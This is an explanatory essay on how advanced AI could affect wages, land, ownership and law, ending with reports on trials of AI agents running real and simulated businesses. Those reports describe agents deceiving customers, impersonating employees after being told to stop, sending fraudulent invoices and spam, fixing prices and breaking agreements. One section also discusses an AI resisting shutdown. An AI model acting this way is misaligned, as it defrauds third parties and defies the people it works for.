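Barnett thinks AI could multiply faster than equipment at first, which would push wages down sharply. Chipmakers can add computing capacity quickly, but doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking. But AI could also help build equipment and improve technology. In the last row of the table, technology only has to become 1.4 times as productive to bring her wage back to $100. Barnett therefore finds it plausible that wages will hold up or even rise for many years.

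He doubts that technology can improve forever. At just 1 percent a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows, adding more AI and equipment to the same land and energy will lower wages.

Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger limited how far wages could fall. If people couldn't afford food, some died, and wages recovered because there were fewer workers. In an economy full of AI workers, human deaths would hardly reduce the supply of labor. Wages could keep falling to the cost of running an AI system that does the same work, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

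AI's effect on wages depends on whether it needs workers. A power loom needed someone to run it, so more looms made weavers more useful. An AI system that can also run the loom competes with the weaver. One objection is that AI is capital, and more capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. Moving AI from labor (*L*) to capital (*K*) in the formula would turn a 94 percent pay cut into an elevenfold raise, but the AI system would still compete with the weaver.

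Critics can also say that AI won't take over every job at once. Some professions require a license or leave little room for error. People might move into managing teams of AI systems, and if there were less work worth doing, they could take longer vacations or retire earlier. This is a good argument against a sudden collapse of wages, and Barnett's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance within 20 years may be too high. The argument is weaker over the next 100 years, because AI could learn to manage too.

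Land could become expensive long before a society gets close to the physical limits of technology, when it would be so rich that low wages might seem a strange thing to worry about. In the last row of the table, her wage falls by only 29 percent, but rents rise about 700-fold. If a year's wages could once rent 10 hectares, they can now rent 100 square meters. Better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so it helps only if it reduces the land needed to grow her food.

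This is probably too gloomy about the near future, because the formula treats all land as the same. Data centers don't need fertile soil, so they could go in deserts or at sea before they took over farmland. But the formula does show how people could struggle to afford food even if wages rose.

### Could people trade among themselves?

People would still have needs and skills even if nobody with machines wanted to hire them. A farmer could feed a carpenter in exchange for a new roof, as people did long before there were robots. They could make this trade even if machines did both jobs better, as long as neither could afford to hire the machines.

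But people would struggle to keep their money in an economy of their own. Patel pointed out that people will want some machine-made goods, while machines have no use for a human barista. Suppose a town has $100,000 in circulation, and each time the money changes hands, people spend 20 percent of it on goods from outside. If nobody outside buys anything from the town, it has about $11,000 left after ten rounds. If the town issued its own currency, people could go on paying one another for lessons and haircuts. But outsiders would have no reason to accept that currency, so the town couldn't import medicine or solar panels unless it had something to sell.

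Land is a bigger problem. Suppose 100 families live on 100 hectares and grow food worth $500 per hectare a year. A machine company would pay $5,000 per hectare a year to use the same land for solar power. If the families rent their land, they can't match that price and will have to leave.

If the families own the land, they can refuse, but taxes could still force them out. If investors expect a return of 5 percent, a hectare that earns $5,000 a year is worth $100,000. A property tax of 1 percent would cost the families $1,000 a year for that hectare, twice the value of what they grow on it.

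They could pay the tax by leasing 20 of their 100 hectares to the company. Leasing another 10 would bring in $50,000 a year, as much as all their crops used to be worth. They would then be living partly on income from their property, which is a different reason for people to stay in the economy. People need land to run an economy of their own, but anyone who owned enough of it would be rich enough not to need one.

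They would need energy too. Modern farms depend on fuel, fertilizer and machinery, and if the families couldn't buy these from outside, they would have to make them or go without. A large group of people that kept enough land, mines, power plants and factories could in principle live about as well as people do today, because people already make these things with today's technology. A single village cut off from trade would be much poorer, and its harvests might be too small to feed everyone.

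Legal protection could make up for some of this. A government could set aside farmland and water that nobody could sell to a machine company, tax farms according to what they grow, and guarantee each household some electricity at a fixed price. It would also have to stop companies from draining the rivers or taking the land. The machine companies would lose out under these protections, and the families' taxes would hardly pay for a police force strong enough to resist them. A separate human economy would therefore depend on a government willing and able to protect it.

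### Would machines need any of this?

If every musician, nurse and tutor stopped working, their customers would miss them, but robots could go on mining ore and building other robots. However, if each new robot still took an hour of human labor, a strike by the workers who supplied it would stop production.

A high labor share doesn't show which of these worlds we are in. In Trammell's formula, people receive 99 percent of income when *K* is 10, but he combines it with an equation in which robots build robots without human help. People could earn nearly all the money in an economy where machines did nearly all the physical work. Taste would make machines depend on people only if buyers cared who mined the ore and assembled the parts, as well as who served the coffee. Trammell doubts that many people care that much about what happens deep in a supply chain.

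Comparative advantage gives the owners of machines a reason to trade with people, but not necessarily a strong one. In the lesson example, hiring the teacher for an hour would save an owner at most six minutes of the AI system's time. Hiring her and correcting her mistakes could easily cost more than those six minutes are worth.

People's tastes could still affect how large the machine economy became. If everyone had enough machine-made goods and wanted only human company, another robot would be worth almost nothing, so there would be little reason to build it. But one rich owner, or one company devoted to growth, with a use for more robots would be enough to keep the machine economy growing. The labor share would then fall, and the pianist and her audience might have to bid against that owner or company for the land under the concert hall.

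## Would human ownership and law keep people in it?

The simplest objection to the idea of an economy without people is that people own the machines. Every machine today belongs to a person, a company with shareholders, or a government with citizens. If this never changed, machines could do all the work and their output would still be somebody's income.

But the reply doesn't specify who "we" are. If a thousand families owned every machine, the economy would have human owners, but nearly everyone else could matter as little to it as if the machines owned themselves.

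### Who would own the machines?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel discuss the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because as long as machines needed workers, building more of them raised wages and lowered the return on each machine. But they think that once machines no longer need workers, nothing will correct the gap and Piketty's claim will become true.

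Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If a tenth of the population shared all income equally and the rest had none, the coefficient would be 0.9. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

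If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But poorer households keep much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to automated production. Trammell and Patel therefore expect a higher figure, perhaps 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

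Small savers may also earn lower returns than large investors. Many fast-growing AI companies don't sell shares to the public, and private firms now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. If large investors earned 10 percent a year and small ones 8 percent, a dollar invested by a large investor would be worth two and a half times as much after 50 years as a dollar invested by a small one.

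Poor countries and young people would each lose a usual way to catch up. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines for workers who had few of them, but this wouldn't help if the machines needed no workers. Young people save from their wages. Without wages, they could get wealth only through inheritance or gifts, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

### Would a tax on capital help?

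Trammell and Patel conclude that only a high, progressive and global tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because investors can shift their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, starts putting all her returns into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If it earns 100 percent a year, as it might when robots build robots, this takes about seven months.

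*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) disputes both the forecast and the remedy. The labor share can fall to zero in this way only if investors keep finding it worthwhile to build machines, however many already exist. The return must cover the machines' loss of value and compensate savers for waiting. Rapid progress increases that loss by making older machines obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want another 3 percent, each new machine has to earn 33 percent a year. A robot that can build a copy of itself in one year easily meets this standard, but one that needs four years doesn't. If scarce land or energy eventually pushed the return below 33 percent, building would stop, perhaps with 70 or 80 percent of income going to capital.

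This is a good argument against assuming wages must disappear. It is less reassuring about ownership, because people without capital would still compete for the remaining 20 or 30 percent of income.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax and the government takes half of the return, machines have to earn 10 percent before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. A global tax doesn't prevent this, because savers can still consume more and build less. The objection matters only while people earn wages, though the tax can still slow growth after that.

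Governments could tax consumption or land instead. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge in a later addition to their essay. But it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, which is a small share of income today.

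The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine AI that dominates everything while property law stays as it is, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. The same doubt applies to the argument that people would keep their place in the economy because they own the machines. If machines also did the work of police and soldiers, owners would depend on those machines to enforce their property rights.

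### Owning without directing

Shareholders rarely run the companies they own. A woman with shares in a mining company doesn't choose its suppliers. She relies on directors and auditors to notice if something goes wrong, and she can vote against the directors or sell her shares. This works only if somebody understands what the company is doing. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, Catalini and colleagues similarly conclude that people's control over a machine-run economy would depend on checking what AI agents do.

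An owner who wanted more control might not be able to afford it. Suppose two firms sell the same part for $100, and each spends $95 to make it. One also has a person approve every major decision, which adds $3 per part in salaries and delays. It earns $2 per part, while its rival earns $5. If the rival cuts its price to $97, the first firm has to match it and loses $1 on every part. The company will then shrink unless its owners drop the approvals.

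A law that made both firms pay for the approvals would remove the disadvantage, except against competitors in countries without such a law. A firm with no close competitors could also afford to keep people involved.

An owner who no longer directs her company may not mind as long as it pays dividends, since she can spend them as she likes. Losing control matters when the company stops paying dividends and puts all its money into more mines. She then needs to be able to find out why and replace whoever made the decision.

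### Losing influence step by step

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy without anyone taking it from them. In their account, economies serve people because people influence them. People sometimes do this on purpose, by going on strike or boycotting a company. More often they do it without trying, because firms need workers, pay them, and then compete for their spending. This influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

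AI weakens people's influence over the economy by taking over their work. A firm can copy an AI system in far less time than it takes to train an expert, and it doesn't have to pay the copy a minimum wage. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves firms even more dependent on AI. Firms then let AI choose suppliers and investments. As wages shrink, households buy a smaller share of what firms make, and a strike or boycott no longer costs a firm much.

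People might turn to the government for an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would only move the problem from the economy to the government. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position, while its citizens would rely on it for their entire income. If machines also replaced the police and the army, there would be no human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence the laws that are supposed to restrain them.

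This argument does not require any AI system to disobey its owner. One objection is that people would see what was happening and stop. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each firm and each country would feel pressure to continue even if all of them would rather not. This is convincing for small firms in a competitive market, but less so for a large country, which can set rules for everyone who sells there.

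AI could also give people more influence. A shareholder who can't read a company's accounts could have her own AI agent read them and vote for her. An economy can still go wrong even if every AI system in it does as its owner asks, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, but such systems would make it easier for people to notice the problem and organize.

The comparison with oil states isn't conclusive either. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, which suggests that oil income does less damage where institutions are already strong. But nobody has shown how well institutions would hold up if the government needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their service. David Duvenaud, who worked on the paper with Kulveit, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that he had yet to see an especially plausible path on which human interests would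 be respected.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which the law removes human owners. People befriend humanoid robots and come to see owning them as slavery. More and more places give robots the same rights as people, and some ban the ownership of intelligent robots. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do most of the producing and consuming and outnumber human voters. Solar panels then replace farms because they are more profitable, and most people starve, although nobody meant to kill them.

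Critch and Tsimerman present this as an avoidable possibility, and their dates look far too early. It would take several separate bad decisions, including letting robots vote and letting them displace farming. But the story shows that human ownership of machines is a legal rule, which a legislature could change for generous reasons.

### What the law allows today

Legal systems in the United States, Canada and Europe distinguish between subjects, which can have rights and duties, and objects, which can't. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has addressed the question. An AI system therefore can't own a mine or sue a customer who doesn't pay. If it harms someone, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible, such as its manufacturer.

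An AI program can make contracts that bind the person or company using it. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract between their users even if no person reviews it.

Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be human, and Germany requires the same of managing directors. An AI system therefore cannot formally run a corporation in either place, but these rules don't prevent directors from following its advice every time.

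The European Union leaves the question of who counts as a legal person largely to its member countries. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". The Commission never proposed this, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems didn't need legal personality. EU law instead puts responsibility on people and companies. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them. For products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, new rules make manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI.

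Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. States also allow only licensed people to practice medicine and law, so a clinic may let AI draft a diagnosis but generally needs a doctor to take responsibility for it. Such rules can keep people employed even where a machine does the work better. But they mostly protect human patients and clients, and few would apply to a robot mine that sold ore to a robot smelter.

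It can be hard to hold owners liable for what their AI agents do. Hadfield and Koh point out that courts seldom hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control. If an owner tells her agent to make $1 million and it invents a new kind of fraud, she may have a good defense, and the victims may get nothing. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may have to write new liability rules for agents and license the agents for particular kinds of work, as they do with lawyers.

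### Companies and agents without an owner

An AI system might get most of the benefits of ownership without becoming a legal person. In 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this could work with an American limited liability company, whose owners are called members. Somebody sets up a company as its only member, writes an agreement that it will do whatever a certain AI system decides, and then resigns. No person is left in the company, but it can still own property, sign contracts and go to court.

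Many states' laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern suggested that two companies could avoid dissolution by becoming each other's members. Other legal scholars doubt that courts would accept this arrangement, which goes against the purpose of these laws. It is unclear whether a statute like Utah's would prevent it, because the legal person would be the company and the AI system would only tell it what to do.

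Countries could also disagree about whether to grant AI systems legal personality. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that a state could almost certainly grant them some form of it, and that other states would probably recognize it. A single small country that wanted the registration fees might therefore be enough to give AI-run companies legal status.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register to shut out ownerless agents. An agent whose ownership was unclear couldn't join, and one that lost contact with its owner would lose its credentials when they expired. Banks and marketplaces in the system would refuse to deal with either. The proposal would work only as well as those checks, and two ownerless agents that traded metal for electricity with each other wouldn't need a bank.

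*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) would treat an ownerless agent more like a ship. Courts can seize a ship to pay for the harm it causes, even if its owner is in another country. In the same way, they could seize an agent's money and computers without deciding whether it deserved the rights of a person. Alexander and colleagues caution that an action against a ship or a cargo settles people's claims to it and doesn't turn it into a legal subject.

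### Should AI systems have property rights?

Some scholars want to give AI systems property rights to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider a capable AI system whose goals differ from ours. The owner has a strong incentive to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system has one to resist.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people and the AI system each get 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3. The threat of punishment doesn't help much, because the AI system already expects its owner to shut it down.

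Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI system could then, for example, sell people a cure for a disease in exchange for computing power. If trade raises the value of peace to each side from 3 to 13, peace is worth more than a surprise attack, which is still worth 4. Each side would still do better to attack if it expected an attack, so some trust would be necessary. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be shut down would achieve less, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful.

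Property would also give AI systems something to lose. *Beyond Control*, a forum post in favor of such rights, notes that fines deter only those who own something. But this doesn't fit well with *Against Coercion* (2026), which would give each AI system an inalienable right to its own software and the computers it needs. If a court can't take these away, it can't use them to pay the system's victims. Courts would also have to decide whom to fine, since an AI system that expects to lose a case could pass its money to a copy of itself and argue that the copy is somebody else.

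Critics also doubt that the gains from trade would last. In the example, an AI system that gained less than 1 from trade with people would be better off attacking. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for longer than many expect. But the gains from trade could still be small, and they would be smallest when AI is most capable and most dangerous in a conflict. The AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) also discusses whether companies could profit from AI systems with rights. A company that has spent billions training an AI system won't want it to keep its own wages. Another forum post in favor of rights, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, concedes that the idea looks risky and would probably be very unpopular at first.

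Salib and Goldstein's proposal might prevent a war but still help bring about an economy without people. In Korinek's land example, machines could crowd out everyone only if land rent paid for the machines' upkeep. As long as machines can't own land, the rent must go to people or companies. An AI system with full property rights could buy land, and since it wouldn't need to retire or support a family, it could reinvest nearly everything it earned. A legislature persuaded by the proposal could limit this risk by letting AI systems own money and computing power but not land.

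Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, proposes an index of how much of the economy would belong to AI systems if they became owners. The index adds the earnings of AI workers to the income from capital that AI owns, and divides the sum by total income. If AI workers earn 30 dollars out of 100, AI-owned capital earns 20, and people get the other 50, the index is 50 percent. But if people own the AI workers, they also receive the 30 dollars, and only 20 percent of income belongs to AI systems.

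### Giving everyone a claim

Even if only people could be owners, most people would need a way to become owners or share in owners' income. A negative income tax shares that income through the tax system. Suppose the government guarantees everyone $20,000 a year and reduces the payment by 40 cents for each dollar of other income. Someone who earns $30,000 gets $8,000, for a total of $38,000, and anyone who earns more than $50,000 pays tax.

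A universal basic income pays everyone the full $20,000. With a 40 percent tax on all other income, each person ends up with the same amount as under the negative income tax. The choice between them would matter even less after full automation, because most people would have no other income.

According to *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), the more important difference between proposals is how much control they give people over the machines. A basic income gives people little control, because they can influence companies only by voting for politicians who regulate and tax them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote them. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to pay for public services. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves, and the law may restrict their right to sell.

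Shares are also a more secure source of income than taxes if a company moves abroad. Suppose a country collects $30 per citizen from a 30 percent tax on an AI company's profits. If the company leaves, the country may lose all of that revenue. If citizens own 30 percent of the company instead, they are still entitled to their $30, provided that the new host country respects their shares.

But people can't spend all the returns on their capital and also keep their share of the economy. Say a public fund and private investors each own half of all capital, which earns 10 percent a year. The fund pays out everything it earns, and the investors reinvest everything. After 30 years, the fund still pays citizens the same amount each year but owns only about 5 percent of all capital. If it paid out half of its earnings, it would own about 20 percent. As a remedy, Trammell and Patel mention a law that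 would force the very rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth.

Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reported in June that President Trump and progressive Democrats had both suggested public ownership. According to *Welcome to June 7, 2026* (2026), from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, OpenAI was considering a gift of shares to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to transfer half of the leading AI companies' equity to such a fund. A half share would give the public a real say in how these companies are run, while a small gift of shares might pay a dividend without changing who makes the decisions.

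### Could people defend their claims?

A later government could cancel a basic income or confiscate shares. Any claim on the machines' output therefore depends on whether people who no longer produce anything could make others respect it.

Trammell and Ho don't think the prospects are hopeless. Rich countries already support many people whose work earns little, especially the elderly. Each rich person pays taxes partly because courts funded by the other rich people would pursue her if she cheated. An arrangement like this could continue after the people it supports have stopped working. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution might become easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work.

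However, today's pensioners are a special case. They vote in large numbers, they worked for most of their lives, and the people who pay for them expect to grow old too. Owners of machines wouldn't expect to join the people living on transfers. A whole population without work would also have lost the power to strike, which helped earlier generations win the vote.

Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from being able to destroy as well as from being needed. If AI made dangerous weapons easy to build, even people without jobs could be hard to ignore. They don't recommend giving everyone such weapons, but they think a society could deliberately spread power in safer ways, much as people took up exercise once their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

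Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment and a switch that could shut it down or destroy it. People could then stop production together, as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the switches would carry immense risks if badly designed, since a criminal or a foreign army might seize them. Owners would also have a reason to build new factories without switches. A law would have to require switches in every new factory, and someone would have to inspect for them, so even this plan relies on a government that takes the citizens' side.

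Voters could therefore probably get shares, or switches, more easily while companies still need their work and governments still need their taxes.

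## How far can AI systems run businesses and trade on their own today?

Trials in which AI agents run real businesses give some idea of how much companies still need people. Since 2025, researchers have put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and small online companies. Only the vending machines clearly became profitable, and people stocked them.

### Vending machines

In the first trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop from a small refrigerator in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI in real businesses, restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler.

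The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. After an employee questioned its discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a time it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

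Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. Results improved in the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

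Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is the danger Catalini and colleagues see in having AI check AI.

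People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked purchases before the agent made them. They also kept the agents out of legal trouble. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

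Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to trick the agents. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. By then they could handle ordinary buying and selling fairly easily, but they couldn't yet cope with customers who set out to exploit them.

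### A shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs ran a larger experiment, described in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to run a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the shop's two human employees.

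The store had $60,000 left by September, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months' rent alone would come to $37,500, so a human manager might have lost money there too. But a reporter who visited on a sunny afternoon found no other customers and little worth buying.

One of the clerks working under Luna, the AI manager, said it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to pick up an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistook for a loose coaster. Still, he called it a decent manager and liked how flexible it was about time off.

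In August Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, with a lot of human help. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An Andon Labs founder said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

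Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages human baristas. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent posted a barista job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. It was worse at ordering supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, which would probably have made the eggs explode.

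Some of Mona's behavior was deceptive. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona wrote to alcohol licensing officials under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that they would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

The café opened in mid-April. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that it had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time costs, so it was too early to call the café a failure. By November, customers were making fewer than 10 purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days,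 running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Online companies

An online company comes closer to a business without workers because it doesn't need anyone to stack shelves. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing and had spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on their own computing.

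Some of the agents tried dishonest methods. After service providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many emails, it switched to invoicing strangers for work it hadn't done, billing more than $12,000 in total. Grok 4.5 sent spam to about 780 job seekers whose addresses it had collected from an online forum. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices and shut down the accounts. Almost all of the agents chose to spend most of their time asleep.

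The rules were stricter in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three of the strongest models available each started five companies. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that every company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and no human help. The agents couldn't contact strangers uninvited. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The companies launched on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours:

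| Model | Sales by its five companies | Average loss per company | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. According to 新智元's Chinese account of the trial, *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data, but it was correct for such a short test.

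Claude's 11 sales brought in $698, or about $63 each. On average, each of its companies spent about $340 and earned about $140. That is a poor return, but few people could start a company and make a profit in just over three days either. The buyers were strangers, and an agent had thought up and advertised the things they bought by itself. None of the models in Bottleneck Labs' trial three months earlier had managed to sell anything in this way.

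### Simulated companies

Agents do much better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, also by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The score is the agent's average balance over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record of $11,182.

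This is a big change from late 2024, when Andon Labs started work on the first version. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, the best model of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.5, concluded that somebody had hacked its bank account and tried to report the crime to the FBI. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten Andon Labs' human baseline. Real vending machines became profitable within months, so progress in the simulation did come before progress in the real world. But models that can run a simulated vending machine for a year still lose money on a real café, where rent and wages are due even when there are no customers.

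AI agents do worse in CEO-Bench, a harder simulation in which they start with $1 million and run a made-up software company for 500 days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most agents go bankrupt, and that a simple fixed rule without AI beats nearly all of them. Princeton University researchers designed the simulation so that costs arrive at once but the benefits of a decision may take weeks. Agents also have to guess what customers think from cancellations and complaints.

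### Agents that trade with one another

In all these trials, an agent sells to people, real or simulated. A machine-only economy would need agents that can do business with other agents, and the evidence that they can is more mixed.

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the deals at about 4.

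Some of the purchases were odd. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent had permission to buy itself a present and chose 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Someone with the weaker agent who sold one item and bought another would be about $5 worse off, in a market where the average item cost $20. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

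The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals just as fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. The market was small and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, but the result supports the worry that people can lose out without knowing it, even when they can read every word of the negotiations.

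Satisfied customers may still have missed better deals. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested this more strictly by using invented customers and businesses, so its researchers could calculate the best possible matches. Agents for the customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor, and agents for the businesses made offers. The strongest models came close to the best result when the search tool showed them suitable businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. They also strongly tended to accept the first offer, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If real shopping agents behaved like this, sellers would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

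AI agents are less friendly as rivals than as colleagues. In a competitive version of the simulated vending business, several agents run machines in the same place and can email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink, then charged $2.14 itself. One of those rivals, Opus 5, offered truces that it planned to break. It broke 11 price agreements, while Sol broke 2 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke 1. Opus 5 also lied to suppliers about cheaper quotes and ignored valid refund requests.

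The other agents spent half the simulation asking management to fine or disqualify Opus 5, but management never answered. Real customers would have gained from some of these betrayals, since a broken price agreement means cheaper drinks. But the least trustworthy agent made the most money, and an agent that breaks promises about prices may also break promises about deliveries.

Training can reduce deception. After Andon Labs reported the behavior of Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed how it trained a later model, Opus 4.8, which deceived others much less. The improvement apparently didn't last, given what Opus 5 did. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents could keep bargains because they can read each other's code, but the agents Andon Labs studied could judge one another only by emails and prices, so that idea remains open.

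### Shopping agents and payments between machines

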